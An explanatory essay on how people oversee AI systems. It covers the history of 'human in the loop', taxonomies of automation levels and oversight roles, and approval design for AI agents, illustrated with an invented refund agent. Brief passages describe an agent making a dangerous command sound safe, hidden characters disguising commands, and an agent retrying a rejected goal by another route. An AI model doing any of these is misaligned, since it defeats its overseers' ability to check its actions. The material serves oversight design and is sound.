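# How people oversee and work with AI systems: the mechanisms, their classification and the evidence

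## What it means for a person to be in the loop of an AI system

A "human in the loop" is a person who takes part in the work of an automated system, for example by approving its decisions, watching it run or correcting it afterwards. Companies use the phrase to describe their AI products, and officials use it when discussing rules for those products. The arrangements it covers differ greatly in what the person can prevent.

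An invented case makes the differences easier to see. A shop receives 1,000 refund requests a day and has an AI agent decide them. An agent, here, is a program built on a language model that carries out several steps without an instruction for each: it reads the request, looks up the order, and pays or refuses. It gets 50 of the 1,000 wrong. Some customers receive money the shop does not owe them, and others go without money it does owe. The shop employs a clerk to deal with this, and could give the clerk any of four jobs:

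- The clerk approves each decision before it takes effect. In an eight-hour day that leaves just under 29 seconds per request.
- The clerk watches a dashboard of refund totals and unusual patterns, and can halt the agent. Decisions take effect unless the clerk steps in.
- The clerk receives only the requests that the agent marks as doubtful, perhaps 100 a day. If 30 of the 50 errors sit among the other 900, nobody sees them.
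- The clerk audits last month's log. By then some 1,500 wrong decisions have taken effect. The clerk can reverse some of them and propose changes to the agent's instructions.

The shop could honestly say that a human is in the loop in any of these cases. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, describe two existing uses of the phrase that differ even more. One refers to a worker who labels training examples for a learning system, and the other to a manager who could in theory override a hiring recommendation.

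Specifying the decision process clears up much of the confusion. A decision process is the series of steps from an input to an output that takes effect. In the strict sense, a person is in the loop if the process cannot produce such an output without their contribution. They are on the loop if the process runs by default but they can stop, change or override it. The clerk who approves refunds is in the loop of every refund. The clerk who receives doubtful cases is in the loop of those 100 and has no part in the other 900.

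### Where the phrase comes from

The loop was originally a physical control loop, in which a sensor measures something, a controller compares the measurement with a target, an actuator makes a change, and the sensor measures again. Anderson and Fort (2022), in *Human Where?*, searched old technical documents for the phrase and concluded that engineers were probably using it in conversation in the 1940s. The earliest printed use they found is in a 1958 report by the US Naval Research Laboratory. The idea appears earlier, in a 1954 paper by Birmingham and Taylor on the kind of control problem that arises in aiming missiles.

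An operator who tracked a target with a hand control was an awkward component of a control loop. People adapt to bad equipment, which helps the designer, but it also means that an equation describing a person in one loop fails in the next. Birmingham and Taylor advised designers to demand as little of the operator as possible, ideally a task mathematically no more complex than a simple amplifier's. They treated monitoring for safety as a separate matter. "Human in the loop" therefore began as a name for a part that engineers wanted to simplify and, where they could, replace.

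Roboticists later moved the person out of the inner loop. In what the engineer Thomas Sheridan called supervisory control, a computer runs that loop through its own sensors and actuators, while a person receives information from the computer and reprograms it from time to time. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, accept this as a real loop, since information comes in from the sensors and instructions go back to the actuators. They deny that systems like the refund agent have a loop, because information reaches such a system from many places and the decision does not routinely go back to them. They also note an everyday sense of the phrase, in which someone whom colleagues keep "in the loop" gets information and normally does nothing with it. A clerk who can watch a dashboard but has no way to stop the system is in the loop only in this everyday sense.

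Their objection is fair for a single refund decision, but probably too strong for oversight as a whole. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) models oversight as a control loop in which the overseer monitors the system, assesses the risk, decides whether to intervene, and observes the effect. On that view, the loop runs around the decision system and exists only if someone checks the effect afterwards.

In weapons policy, "in the loop" became part of a scheme for classifying weapons by human control. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) distinguished robotic weapons that use force only on a human command (in the loop), those that act under an operator who can override them (on the loop), and those that act without any human input (out of the loop). It counted on-the-loop weapons as effectively out of the loop if the supervision is too limited. A US Defense Department directive on autonomous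 weapons, issued the same year, used different terms. Human Rights Watch (2013) matched its "on the loop" class to the directive's "human-supervised autonomous weapon system".

The US directive on autonomous weapons does not require a human in the loop. Horowitz (2025), whose Pentagon office rewrote the directive in 2023, explains in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that the drafters left the phrase out on purpose. The directive calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, and a commander can exercise that judgment before anyone launches the weapon. US policy does promise a human in the loop for nuclear weapons.

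Whether a person is in the loop depends on which process is meant. *What does having a person "in the loop" actually mean?*, a training card for British defence projects, describes an air-to-air missile that entered service in 1991. The pilot identifies a hostile aircraft and fires. The missile then flies to a set volume of space, switches on its own radar, finds the target and calculates how to hit it. The pilot is in the loop for the decision to launch but not for the guidance.

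Machine learning researchers had adopted the phrase "human in the loop" by the early 1990s to describe people who train an algorithm. *Society-in-the-Loop* (2017) gives the example of someone who marks an email as spam and so becomes one of many humans in the loop of the filter. The labels change the model, which then produces new output, so this is a loop of learning. The person improves the filter's future decisions but has no say over the messages it has already hidden from other people.

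Writers on law and ethics adopted the phrase late. In its 2019 guidelines, a European Commission expert group used "human in the loop" for a person who can intervene in every decision cycle of a system, a much stronger role than supplying labels. Lawyers often read a similar idea into Article 22 of the EU's data protection law, which restricts decisions based "solely on automated processing". Baum and Laux argue that human oversight in Article 14 of the EU's AI Act is structurally different, because the overseer stands outside the process and can correct it. Wilson and colleagues worry that rules covering only fully automated decisions give companies an incentive to name a human, whatever that human does.

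Anderson and Fort found at least ten meanings of "human in the loop" from these decades, and almost no one arguing about which was right. Each field seems to have kept using its own meaning.

### What each field wants from the person

The fields also had different jobs in mind for the person:

- Human factors researchers study how people perform when they work with machines, in cockpits and control rooms especially. They want an operator who still understands the situation when the automation fails and can act on it.
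- Researchers in human-computer interaction want a person who can make sense of what the system displays and use it well. In a review of safety-critical industries, Bach, Kristiansen and colleagues (2023), in *Unpacking Human-AI Interaction in Safety-Critical Industries*, found that studies mostly measure users' own perceptions, trust and attitudes. Those are weak evidence of whether anyone catches an error.
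- Roboticists want a supervisor who sets goals and steps in occasionally, while the computer handles the moment-to-moment control.
- Machine learning researchers want labels and expert knowledge. In the systems that *Human-in-the-loop or AI-in-the-loop?* (2024) describes under the phrase, the AI remains in control of the decision and the human input guides it to a better model.
- Weapons policymakers want someone who authorises force lawfully and answers for it.
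- Systems engineers want to give each function to whichever of person and machine does it better, and to specify what passes between them. Singh and Szajnfarber (2025), in *Preposition Salad*, complain that academia, government and industry have not clearly defined those mechanisms for AI.
- Lawyers and regulators want a safeguard for the people whom a decision affects. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes human oversight as the safeguard that every legal regime relies on, and asks what has to be true of the human for it to be real.

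These aims can conflict within a single job. A machine learning engineer would send the refund clerk the requests on which the model is least certain, because labels for those requests improve the model most. A lawyer would ask about the customer whose request the agent wrongly refused with complete confidence, so that the clerk never saw it.

### Basic concepts for judging a check

In any field, two rates describe how well a person checks a system's output. The catch rate is the share of faulty outputs that the person notices and stops or corrects. The false-alarm rate is the share of sound outputs that the person wrongly stops or changes.

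Suppose the approving clerk corrects 30 of the agent's 50 wrong decisions and wrongly overturns 19 of the 950 sound ones. The catch rate is 60 percent and the false-alarm rate 2 percent. The shop ends the day with 20 old errors and 19 new ones, 39 in place of 50. If the clerk catches the same 30 but overturns 5 percent of the sound decisions, about 48, the shop ends up with roughly 68 errors and would have done better without the check. Sound decisions outnumber faulty ones nineteen to one here, so even a low false-alarm rate is expensive. (The sum treats all mistakes as equally bad. A real shop would weigh them.)

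A clerk who approves everything raises no false alarms but also catches no errors. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) argues that such routine approval, or rubber-stamping, provides no oversight, even though a person has approved every decision.

Automation bias is one reason a catch rate may be low. It is the tendency to follow a machine's suggestion over other evidence, even when that evidence is correct. A clerk shows this bias by reading a valid receipt but letting the agent's refusal of a refund stand, or by skipping a check because the agent raised no warning. Human Rights Watch suspected the same bias in soldiers who operate an American gun system that shoots down incoming rockets. It quoted the writer Peter Singer, who observed that operators have half a second to override the machine and that few challenge it. But half a second is too short for much thought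 of any kind, so bias may not be why few operators challenge the machine.

A person can also lack situation awareness, an understanding of what is happening in a system, what it means and what is likely to follow. A clerk at a dashboard may notice that refunds have doubled since the morning. A fully aware clerk would also know that a faulty batch of kettles caused the rise and that more claims will arrive tomorrow, so halting the AI agent would be a mistake.

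### Bainbridge's argument

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that better automation tends to make the remaining human work harder. She wrote about industrial process plants, with some examples from flight decks.

The argument starts with a designer who regards the operator as unreliable and automates as much as possible. The operator is left with an arbitrary set of tasks that the designer could not work out how to automate. These include the hard tasks of watching for failures and taking over when one happens.

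Taking over requires skill, which fades without use. An experienced operator brings a process to a new level with a few smooth adjustments, while a novice overshoots and makes the output swing back and forth. An operator who has only monitored for a long time may have become a novice again. When an operator has to take over, the plant is probably already running abnormally, so the operator needs more skill than usual.

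Knowledge also fades without use. People readily recall what they use often, and they learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the result. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of the time relied on the skills of staff who had once run them by hand, and that later generations could not be expected to have those skills. Operators also need to know the plant's present state. In manual plants, they would come in a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for it, but an operator who must act at once on an alarm has no time to do this.

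Monitoring a system is also hard. Bainbridge cited vigilance experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. An alarm can replace visual monitoring, but someone still has to notice when the alarm breaks. Making operators keep a written log does not solve the attention problem, because people can write numbers down without taking them in.

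Checking the computer's decisions seems to be the hardest problem to solve through engineering. The owners installed the computer because it decides better or faster than the operator, but they ask the operator to check its decisions, which Bainbridge called "an impossible task". The operator cannot follow the calculations in real time and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. If human judgment was not good enough to make the decisions, it is unclear what standard the operator should use to judge them.

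As partial remedies, she suggested that operators run the process by hand for a short period in each shift or practise on simulators, although simulators can't reproduce faults that nobody has anticipated. She warned against adding artificial failures to keep people alert, because operators would stop trusting the system. Her last irony was that the most successful systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the largest investment in training operators.

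Only some of this applies to the refund clerk. The part about manual skill hardly applies, because a refund does not start to oscillate and the clerk can usually take a few minutes over a hard one. The vigilance problem depends on how good the agent is. If it makes 50 errors a day, one reaches the approving clerk about every ten minutes. If it improves to five a day, more than an hour and a half passes between errors, and the clerk's job becomes more like the experiments. The part about knowledge applies almost unchanged, and the problem is worse for a clerk who started after the agent was introduced and has never decided refunds alone.

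Later work mostly supports Bainbridge, though the quality of the evidence varies. *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* found the same ironies in newer, faster and more reliable technology, but it drew on published cases and could not establish how common they are. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) extend the argument to AI agents, whose users must pursue their own goal and oversee the agent at the same time. They cite reports of "approval fatigue", in which people stop reading what they approve, and of experienced programmers who treat an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do. Because this is a position paper and some of its evidence is self-reported, it is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

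Many organisations plan to reduce people's role gradually. Practitioners interviewed for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) agreed almost unanimously that a human in the loop is today's default, and many expected a move to people on the loop. One, speaking about the energy industry, proposed to "incrementally release the human" as confidence in the system grows. If Bainbridge was right, people will need more deliberate practice with each such step. In the shop, clerks might get it by still deciding a share of refunds by themselves.

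## How the arrangements are classified

The refund clerk's four jobs differ in how much the agent does by itself, and engineers first classified such arrangements by that amount. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) reviewed the remote control of underwater vehicles, particularly their sensors and manipulator arms. Divers were close to the greatest depth at which they could work, and nobody could yet build a robot to do one-off seabed jobs unaided. The practical course was to let a computer make some of the decisions and leave the rest to an operator at the surface. Sheridan and Verplank described the possible divisions as a scale of ten levels.

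### Levels and stages of automation

Later writers usually quote the scale as Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, restated it. In outline:

1. The computer gives no help, and the person decides and does everything.
2. The computer lists all the options.
3. It narrows them to a few.
4. It suggests one.
5. It carries out its suggestion if the person approves.
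6. It gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts.
7. It acts, and always tells the person afterwards.
8. It acts, and tells the person if asked.
9. It acts, and tells the person if it decides to.
10. It decides everything and ignores the person.

The scale measures different things at different levels. Levels 2 to 4 grade the computer's advice, levels 5 and 6 concern permission, and levels 7 to 9 differ only in what the computer reports. A single scale also implies that more automation leaves the person with less control, which need not be true. If the shop lets its agent decide every refund but holds each payment for a day, a clerk can search, sort and cancel refunds during that day. That clerk may well have more control than one who approves a request every 29 seconds, though the scale ranks the first arrangement as more automated. Sheridan remarked in 2000, with some concern, that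 people had taken the published levels more seriously than expected.

Sheridan and Verplank also distinguished between sharing and trading control, a distinction the scale does not include. An operator and a computer share control when both work on the same task at once, and trade control when one hands the task over completely and may later take it back.

The main addition in 2000 was to separate four kinds of function that a designer can automate: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and carrying the action out. Each can be automated to a different level. Suppose an agent fetches the order, summarises the complaint and sends the money, while the clerk makes the decision. Acquisition, analysis and implementation are highly automated, but the decision is not. The ten levels alone would put this arrangement near the bottom, although everything the clerk knows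 about the case comes through the agent.

Parasuraman and colleagues wanted to help designers choose what to automate and how far. They proposed judging a design first by its effects on human performance, then by factors such as the automation's reliability and the consequences of a wrong action. Their reason, which is close to Bainbridge's, is that automation changes what people do and does not simply reduce their work.

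Even with four stages, some arrangements have no single level. When the agent passes its 100 doubtful requests to the clerk, it handles those at level 4 or below and the other 900 at level 7 or above, so an average level would not describe any of the 1,000 requests.

### Roles for the users of AI agents

AI agents have given the idea of levels a second life. Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, name each of their five levels after the role that remains for the user:

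- An operator directs everything, and the agent acts on command.
- A collaborator plans and carries out tasks together with the agent, and can edit its work or take it over at any point.
- A consultant supplies expertise and preferences when asked, while the agent leads the work over long stretches.
- An approver hears from the agent only when it fails, reaches a risky state or needs permission. The user may set the conditions for this beforehand.
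- An observer can read the activity logs and press an emergency off switch, but has no other way to take part.

Despite its name, OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses a web browser, is an example of the collaborator level. The coding agent Devin is an example of the approver level, and Voyager, which plays Minecraft, is an example of the observer level.

*Approver* is the name most likely to mislead. At level 5 of the older scale, the person approves every action. In the scheme of Feng and colleagues, the approver sees only the exceptions, and this role gives the agent the second-highest autonomy of the five. The shop's clerk, who approves every decision, has no exact place among the roles. The approver level also combines two mechanisms that can fail in different ways. An agent that asks permission for a large refund has made a decision that needs confirming, whereas an agent that has failed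 to read a receipt needs somebody to make the decision.

Feng and colleagues raise open questions about each role. For the approver, they ask how to prevent people from disengaging and giving meaningless approvals. For the observer, they ask what happens after someone presses the off switch. In the shop, pressing it might leave a customer with money in the account and an order still recorded as unpaid.

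One scheme treats the level of autonomy as a designer's choice, separate from how capable the agent is. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of such schemes, includes a scale by Morris and colleagues (2023) on which higher autonomy comes with greater capability. The two also use "consultant" differently. In the first, the consultant is a person advising an AI that leads the work, whereas on the Morris scale it is an AI that helps only when a person calls on it. So a company that describes its product as working "at consultant level" might mean that the AI leads or that it waits for instructions.

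Risk managers have begun to use the five roles. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for classifying agents that companies build for internal use, adopts them and requires stricter governance at each higher level. This rule makes sense only if the levels are steps on a single scale.

### The break between approval and veto

Baum and Laux object that a scale of degrees hides a difference in kind. At level 5 the computer "executes that suggestion if the human approves". At level 6 it "allows the human a restricted time to veto before automatic execution". These levels are one step apart on the scale, but the person's role changes from a gate that every decision has to pass through to a switch that can redirect a process that runs anyway.

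If the clerk falls ill and nobody fills in, no refunds go out at level 5, and customers complain. At level 6, all 1,000 decisions take effect, including the 50 wrong ones, and nobody may notice for a while.

The American Patriot missile system has a semi-automatic and an automatic mode. As Singh and Szajnfarber (2023) describe them, the system fires in semi-automatic mode only if the operator authorises the engagement, and in automatic mode unless the operator overrides it. The same crew can work at the same console in both modes, but if they fail to act through inattention, the system holds fire in semi-automatic mode and fires in automatic mode.

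Baum and Laux intend their account to supplement the levels, not replace them. Their definitions are the ones already applied to the clerk. A person is in the loop if no output takes effect without them, and on the loop if they can change what happens by default. Baum and Laux make the second condition exact by requiring that every default run of the process, meaning a run in which nobody outside the process steps in, produces an output that takes effect.

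A person on the loop can intervene in the AI system, its output before it takes effect, the tools of a person in the loop, that person's own work, or the organisation around them. For example, a manager who notices that the clerk approving an AI system's refunds has stopped reading them, and moves the clerk to other work, is on the loop without handling any refunds.

A person on the loop who intervenes becomes necessary for that one output, so at that moment they can look like a person in the loop. The difference is that a person in the loop is necessary for all the other outputs too.

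The clerk who receives the doubtful requests meets neither of these strict definitions. The clerk is not in the loop of the day's refunds, because 900 decisions take effect without any contribution from a person. The clerk is not on the loop either, because the default run stalls for the other 100. Treating those 100 as a separate process again solves the problem, but people must then decide what counts as one process before they can apply the definitions.

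### When the correction comes, and whose judgment it is

Baum and Laux classify people on the loop by when they can act. Synchronous correction happens before an output takes effect, as when a clerk watching a dashboard can stop a payment. Asynchronous correction happens later, through daily logs or weekly audits, and changes how the system behaves in future. In anticipatory correction, a person sets limits in advance on what the system may do.

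Correction is synchronous if the clerk can stop a decision before it takes effect, however long the delay. This is the case when the shop holds the day's refunds overnight and releases them at nine unless the clerk objects. If the shop pays each refund immediately and the clerk reads the log a minute later, the correction is asynchronous.

Every design choice limits what a system will do, so Baum and Laux count a limit as anticipatory correction only if it applies to a live system in a particular setting and someone can revise it in light of how the system behaves. A cap on refunds that the shop reviews every month qualifies, while a limit that the developer built in permanently counts only as design. Baum and Laux suspect that this kind of correction will matter most for AI agents, which may act too fast, too opaquely and on too large a scale for anyone to react to single decisions.

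Reversing past decisions is a common remedy that does not fit this classification well. The auditing clerk, for example, can reverse some of last month's wrong refusals and send those customers their money. Baum and Laux describe asynchronous correction as aimed at the system's later behaviour, so reversing a past refusal is perhaps best seen as a new decision with a person in the loop.

A separate question is whether the person judges independently of the system. Baum and Laux call the relation "complementary" when the person could in principle have reached the same judgment by other means, and "hybrid" when the judgment could not have had the same content without the system. (Their "complementary" describes how a judgment arises. It does not imply complementarity in the sense of a joint result better than either party's own.) The question is independent of the causal one, so there are four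 combinations:

| | Judges independently of the system | Judges through the system |
|---|---|---|
| **In the loop** | A judge weighs a risk score along with the facts of the case and legal reasoning | A surgeon operates with AI-labelled tissue projected into the field of view |
| **On the loop** | An operator watches warehouse robots on a dashboard and steps in on their own assessment | An intensive-care clinician can override an alert system, but has learned from it what danger looks like |

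Baum and Laux find the clinician's position the most worrying. To correct a system, a person needs some view of the case that does not come from the system, and they can lose that view through long use. The clinician may override an alert and still be reasoning with the concept of risk built into the model.

The phrase "in principle" makes the test too easy to pass. The approving clerk could in principle open the receipt, read the customer's letter and decide afresh, but with 29 seconds per request, the clerk reads the agent's summary instead. Baum and Laux accept that the distinction is a matter of degree and has to be measured empirically. A better test for a working arrangement would probably be how often the person looks at something the system has not prepared.

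### Three test cases

Mandatory sign-off is the easiest arrangement to classify. If a decision cannot take effect until someone signs it, that person is in the loop, even if they sign a thousand forms without reading them. The category is based on the person's position in the causal chain, and whether signing also amounts to oversight is a separate, normative question.

An overseer who never intervenes is harder to classify. Suppose a clerk closely watches a refund agent on a dashboard for a month and never halts it, because nothing goes badly enough wrong. Every refund would have been the same without the clerk. Baum and Laux still count the clerk as on the loop, because the clerk would have intervened if an output had been seriously defective. They add that not intervening also has value, since it certifies the outputs that went through.

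Such a role is very hard to verify. The shop's records would look the same whether the clerk checked everything or nothing. They would also look the same if the halt button had stopped working in the first week, in which case the clerk was not on the loop.

The third case is a car that asks the driver to confirm each lane change, picks its own route around traffic and brakes by itself in an emergency. The driver is in the loop for lane changes and on the loop for routing, which goes ahead unless the driver overrides it. Emergency braking happens too fast for anyone to correct, so the driver has no synchronous role in it. The driver's only possible role in the braking is anticipatory correction, if the car lets them adjust the brakes' sensitivity or the distance at which they trigger, perhaps within a range set by law.

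So one person holds three different positions in one car. This result is desirable, but it leaves room for abuse. Because the car does not move until the driver enters a destination, a carmaker could truthfully say that the driver is in the loop of the journey without mentioning the brakes. The definitions do not specify which process a company should have to describe.

### A decision tree for people and AI

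Baum and Laux classify only what the person does, while the systems engineers Aditya Singh and Zoe Szajnfarber classify the whole arrangement, including cases where an AI system oversees people. They call this arrangement the architecture, meaning which tasks go to the person or the AI system and how the two relate. An architecture is more specific than a policy, such as a rule that a human must have authority over deadly force, but less specific than the detailed design of screens and buttons. Designers can often choose between architectures for the same function. For example, when a driver drifts out of lane, a car can either warn the driver or steer back itself.

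*Architecting Human-AI Systems for Effective Collaboration and Oversight*, a journal article published in November 2025, sets out a taxonomy that Singh and Szajnfarber (2025) had presented as a decision tree two months earlier in *A New Test & Evaluation Regime for Human-AI Systems*. The tree's first question, which is close to Baum and Laux's, is whose action is strictly necessary to complete the loop. The answer can be both parties, mainly the AI, or mainly the person.

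If both the person and the AI are necessary, the arrangement is then classified by what the person does. Someone who does part of the work is in a *human-AI team*, where the division of tasks is either fixed or changes along the way. Someone who directs the AI is a *human approver* if the AI presents one plan and a *human selector* if it presents several.

If the AI is the main actor, the person either oversees it or assists it. What separates these is initiative. An overseer decides when to step in, while an assistant acts only when the AI asks. The tree then divides both roles by access to the controls. Direct access means that the person can operate the system or do its task. With indirect access the person can only influence it, for example by supplying information or changing a setting. For overseers there is a last question, about timing. The branch has six ends:

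- *Command by veto*: the person oversees with direct access and can act before the AI's action is final.
- *Human supervisor*: the person oversees with direct access and can act while the AI operates.
- *Executive command*: the person oversees with indirect access while the AI operates, for example by telling it to be more cautious.
- *Human feedback loop*: the person oversees with indirect access, after the AI has acted.
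- *Human-along-the-loop*: the AI hands a decision or task to the person.
- *Human-under-the-loop*: the AI asks the person for information and goes on by itself.

Singh and Szajnfarber group the first two of these as "human-on-the-loop" and the next two as "human-over-the-loop".

If the person is the main actor, the same questions apply with the roles of person and AI swapped. An AI that can take control on its own initiative, such as automatic emergency braking, is *on* the loop. One that can only warn, such as a lane-departure alarm, is *over* the loop. One that the person hands part of the task to, such as adaptive cruise control, is *along* the loop. One that only supplies information on request is *under* the loop.

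How emergency braking is classified depends on who is taken as the main actor. Baum and Laux take the car as the main actor and treat braking as a process in which the driver has no part. In the tree, the driver is the main actor and braking is the car's check on the driver. Both descriptions are correct, and an engineer would want both, because the first shows that nobody can stop the car from braking on a false alarm and the second shows that the brake exists to catch human error.

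This classification covers all four of the refund clerk's jobs. The clerk who approves each decision is a human approver, the clerk at the dashboard is a human supervisor, and the clerk who audits the log is part of a human feedback loop. The clerk who receives the doubtful requests is along the loop, and Baum and Laux could describe that position only by dividing the process. The question about initiative also shows the weakness of that job, which is that the agent decides what the clerk sees.

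The branch for approval is less settled than the others. The September tree places approvers and selectors among the arrangements in which both parties must act. *Why Architectures that Ignore Humans Fail to Satisfy Policy Objectives*, a dissertation from the same university on the same taxonomy, puts required approval under direct oversight, next to passive watching. Baum and Laux's argument favours the tree's placement, because an approver whose absence halts the work has more in common with a team member than with someone watching a dashboard.

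This scheme is considerably more specific than "in" and "on" the loop, but few people could keep its prepositions apart without the diagram. In an earlier presentation, *Understanding the Tradeoffs of Human-AI System Architecting*, Singh and Szajnfarber described the work as expanding two broad concepts into 11 specific architectures, and they have since compared several of them using a simulated minefield. Others use the same prepositions. *Principles into Practice*, a British guide to military AI, also has a person "over" the loop, with strategic oversight and little detailed control. Its term for a partnership of person and machine, "beside the loop", sounds like Singh and Szajnfarber's "along" but is closer in meaning to their human-AI team.

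### Human involvement as computation

In *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025) look at what the person can contribute to the result. They use the oracle machine from the theory of computation, an idealised computer that can pause, put a question to an outside source (the oracle) and continue with the answer. Here the oracle is a person, who need not be right or even consistent.

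Write T for the machine's program and f for the person's answers. Together they compute a function, T^f. A question to the person is "real" only if different answers lead to different sets of possible outputs. The person may also stop the machine, which then produces nothing, but Chiodo and colleagues do not count that as a different output. They distinguish three types by the number of real questions:

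- In *trivial monitoring* there are none. The machine computes a total function, meaning one with a result for every input, and the person can only let that result through or stop it.
- In *endpoint action* there is exactly one, at the end, and the answer is the output. If t(x) is what the machine prepares from an input x, the result is f(t(x)). Theorists call this a many-one reduction.
- In *involved interaction* there are several, with no limit fixed in advance, and each can depend on earlier answers. This is a Turing reduction.

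In their example, a route planner can offer the driver one route to accept or reject, offer several to choose from, or plan the trip with the driver, including the departure time and the number of stops. Singh and Szajnfarber distinguish an approver from a selector in the same way, by whether the system offers one option or several.

The mathematics does not account for some things that matter a great deal to people. A driver's answers to twenty yes-or-no questions give a route planner the same information as one choice from a list of 2^20 (1,048,576) routes. In theory the planner could replace the questions with the list, but as Chiodo and colleagues point out, no driver could use such a list.

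Chiodo and colleagues prefer involved interaction where it is possible. Each real question the machine asks gives the person some idea of what it is doing at that point, so one large black box becomes a chain of smaller ones. But after an accident, it is harder to tell whose contribution caused the harm. They also warn that many small exchanges can hide superficial engagement. Their argument is theoretical and doesn't show that people who answer more questions catch more errors.

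Their classification groups arrangements differently from Baum and Laux's. A clerk who must approve each refund and a clerk who may veto it are both trivial monitors, because each can only stop the result. The classification does not distinguish levels 5 and 6, because the formalism does not represent what happens when the person says nothing. It does represent whether the person can contribute anything of their own to the decision, which Baum and Laux leave out. A clerk who can change a refusal into a part refund has more influence than either of the other two.

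"Trivial" is an unfortunate word for some of these cases. For a missile battery, producing no output means not firing, so a person who can stop it from firing has the most important power over it. Chiodo and colleagues accept that stopping a machine can be a crucial safety role. It also requires less ability than correcting the machine, because the person has to recognise an error but doesn't have to be able to do the task.

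### The names side by side

The table lists plain terms for ten mechanisms with the nearest name in each scheme, though many of the matches are approximate. It has no column for the four stages of Parasuraman and colleagues because those stages divide up the machine's work, and any of the mechanisms could apply at any stage.

| Plain term | Sheridan and Verplank | Feng and colleagues | Baum and Laux | Singh and Szajnfarber | Chiodo and colleagues |
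|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | Level 5 | Approver, for exceptions only | In the loop | Human approver | Trivial monitoring |
| Veto | Level 6 | No name | On the loop, synchronous | Command by veto | Trivial monitoring |
| Supervision | Level 6 or 7, roughly | Observer | On the loop, synchronous | Human supervisor; executive command if access is indirect | Trivial monitoring, if the person can only stop the system |
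| Deferral | No single level | Consultant; approver when the agent fails | In the loop of the deferred cases | Human-along-the-loop | Endpoint action, for the deferred cases |
| Takeover | A drop to a lower level | Collaborator | On the loop, synchronous | Human supervisor, or human-along-the-loop if the AI asks | Trivial monitoring |
| Decision support | Levels 2 to 4 | Operator, roughly | In the loop | Human selector; AI-under-the-loop or AI-over-the-loop | Endpoint action |
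| Shared work | No level | Collaborator | In the loop, if the person's part is necessary | Human-AI team | Involved interaction |
| AI that monitors a person | No level | No name | No name | AI-on-the-loop or AI-over-the-loop | No name |
| Limits set in advance | No level | The approver's conditions | On the loop, anticipatory | Executive command, roughly | No name |
| Review afterwards | Levels 7 to 9, which cover only reporting | The observer's logs | On the loop, asynchronous | Human feedback loop | No name |

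*Human-in-the-loop or AI-in-the-loop?* proposes another name, "AI-in-the-loop", for decision-support systems in which the person is in control and the AI supports them.

The names fit the takeover row worst. Chiodo and colleagues class the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018 as trivial monitoring, since the driver could not alter the software's decisions. But the driver could brake or take the wheel, and steering around a pedestrian does more than stop the software. The label therefore describes the driver's control over the software but not over the car.

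The classifications have different gaps. The ten levels do not cover who starts an exchange or arrangements that vary from case to case. Feng and colleagues define roles only for the agent's user, which leaves out an auditor in another department and a customer who wants to appeal. Baum and Laux cover timing and independence but have no category for a machine that checks a person. Singh and Szajnfarber have one, but their timings begin just before the AI's action becomes final, so limits set in advance have no proper branch. Their tree also has no question about whether the person judges independently. Chiodo and colleagues leave out time, so their classification does not distinguish a clerk who has 29 seconds from one who has a day.

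None of the schemes records the share of an AI system's errors that people catch. Two shops could be classified the same way under every scheme even if the clerk at one stops 30 of the agent's 50 daily errors and the clerk at the other stops none.

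## Approval before the system acts

Approval means that a proposed action or a finished piece of work takes effect only if a person agrees to it. The shop's approving clerk does this for single refund decisions, but people also approve larger things:

- *One proposed action.* The agent proposes to refund a kettle, and the clerk says yes or no.
- *One of several options.* The agent offers a refund, a part refund or a replacement, and the clerk picks one.
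- *A whole plan.* The agent sets out how it will handle every return from a faulty batch, then carries out the steps without asking again.
- *Finished work.* The agent rewrites the shop's returns page, and the clerk reads it before it goes online.

Someone approving a single proposal has to check it against an outside standard, such as the receipt or the shop's rules, while someone selecting from a list can simply compare the options with each other. The best of three bad options may then look quite good. If the agent has misread the receipt, all three offers probably rest on the same mistake. The person selecting therefore needs a "none of these" button, because without one they can influence what the agent does but can't stop it.

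Approving a plan spares the person a request at every step, and *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) lists it among the ways to reduce fatigue. But the person agrees to steps whose details don't exist yet. For example, they may approve "Cancel duplicate orders" without realizing that the agent could treat two identical birthday presents as duplicates. (If the user and the agent write the plan together, that is shared work.) When the person approves finished work instead, all the details exist, but there may be more of them than anyone wants to read. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, mention an experiment by Zhou and colleagues in which 48 participants preferred confirming at points along the way to confirming once at the end. However, people may prefer an arrangement even if it doesn't help them catch more errors.

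### What a reviewer needs

To judge a request, a person has to know what the action is and what it will do. Most approval requests in AI products show a raw command on a single line, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security*. Programmers can often judge such a command and other users typically can't, but even programmers may learn little from it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a request to run a setup script, which looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains. Of the 290 incident reports in that paper, 31 involved approval requests that gave the user too little information, and another 80 involved users who had switched on automatic approval.

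In many agents, the language model writes the description of its own command, so it can make a dangerous command sound safe. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) recommends that the harness, the program that runs the model's commands and passes its requests to the user, put its own warning above the model's description. The harness should also display hidden characters as codes, because an attacker can use them to disguise a command.

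Reviewers also need time. The clerk has 29 seconds per request. A programmer interviewed by Salerno and colleagues complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which defeated the purpose of a fast agent.

Finally, the person must be able to refuse, and the refusal must have a clear meaning. A user who rejects a command may object to that command or to the whole approach. If the agent assumes the user objects only to the command, it may try another way to get the same result. Salerno and colleagues recommend giving users a separate answer for each objection. The system also needs a rule for when the person doesn't answer. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* holds that, while the harness is running, a request should stay open until the person answers it. If requests were approved automatically after a minute, the person would have only a veto, even if the screen still displayed "approve".

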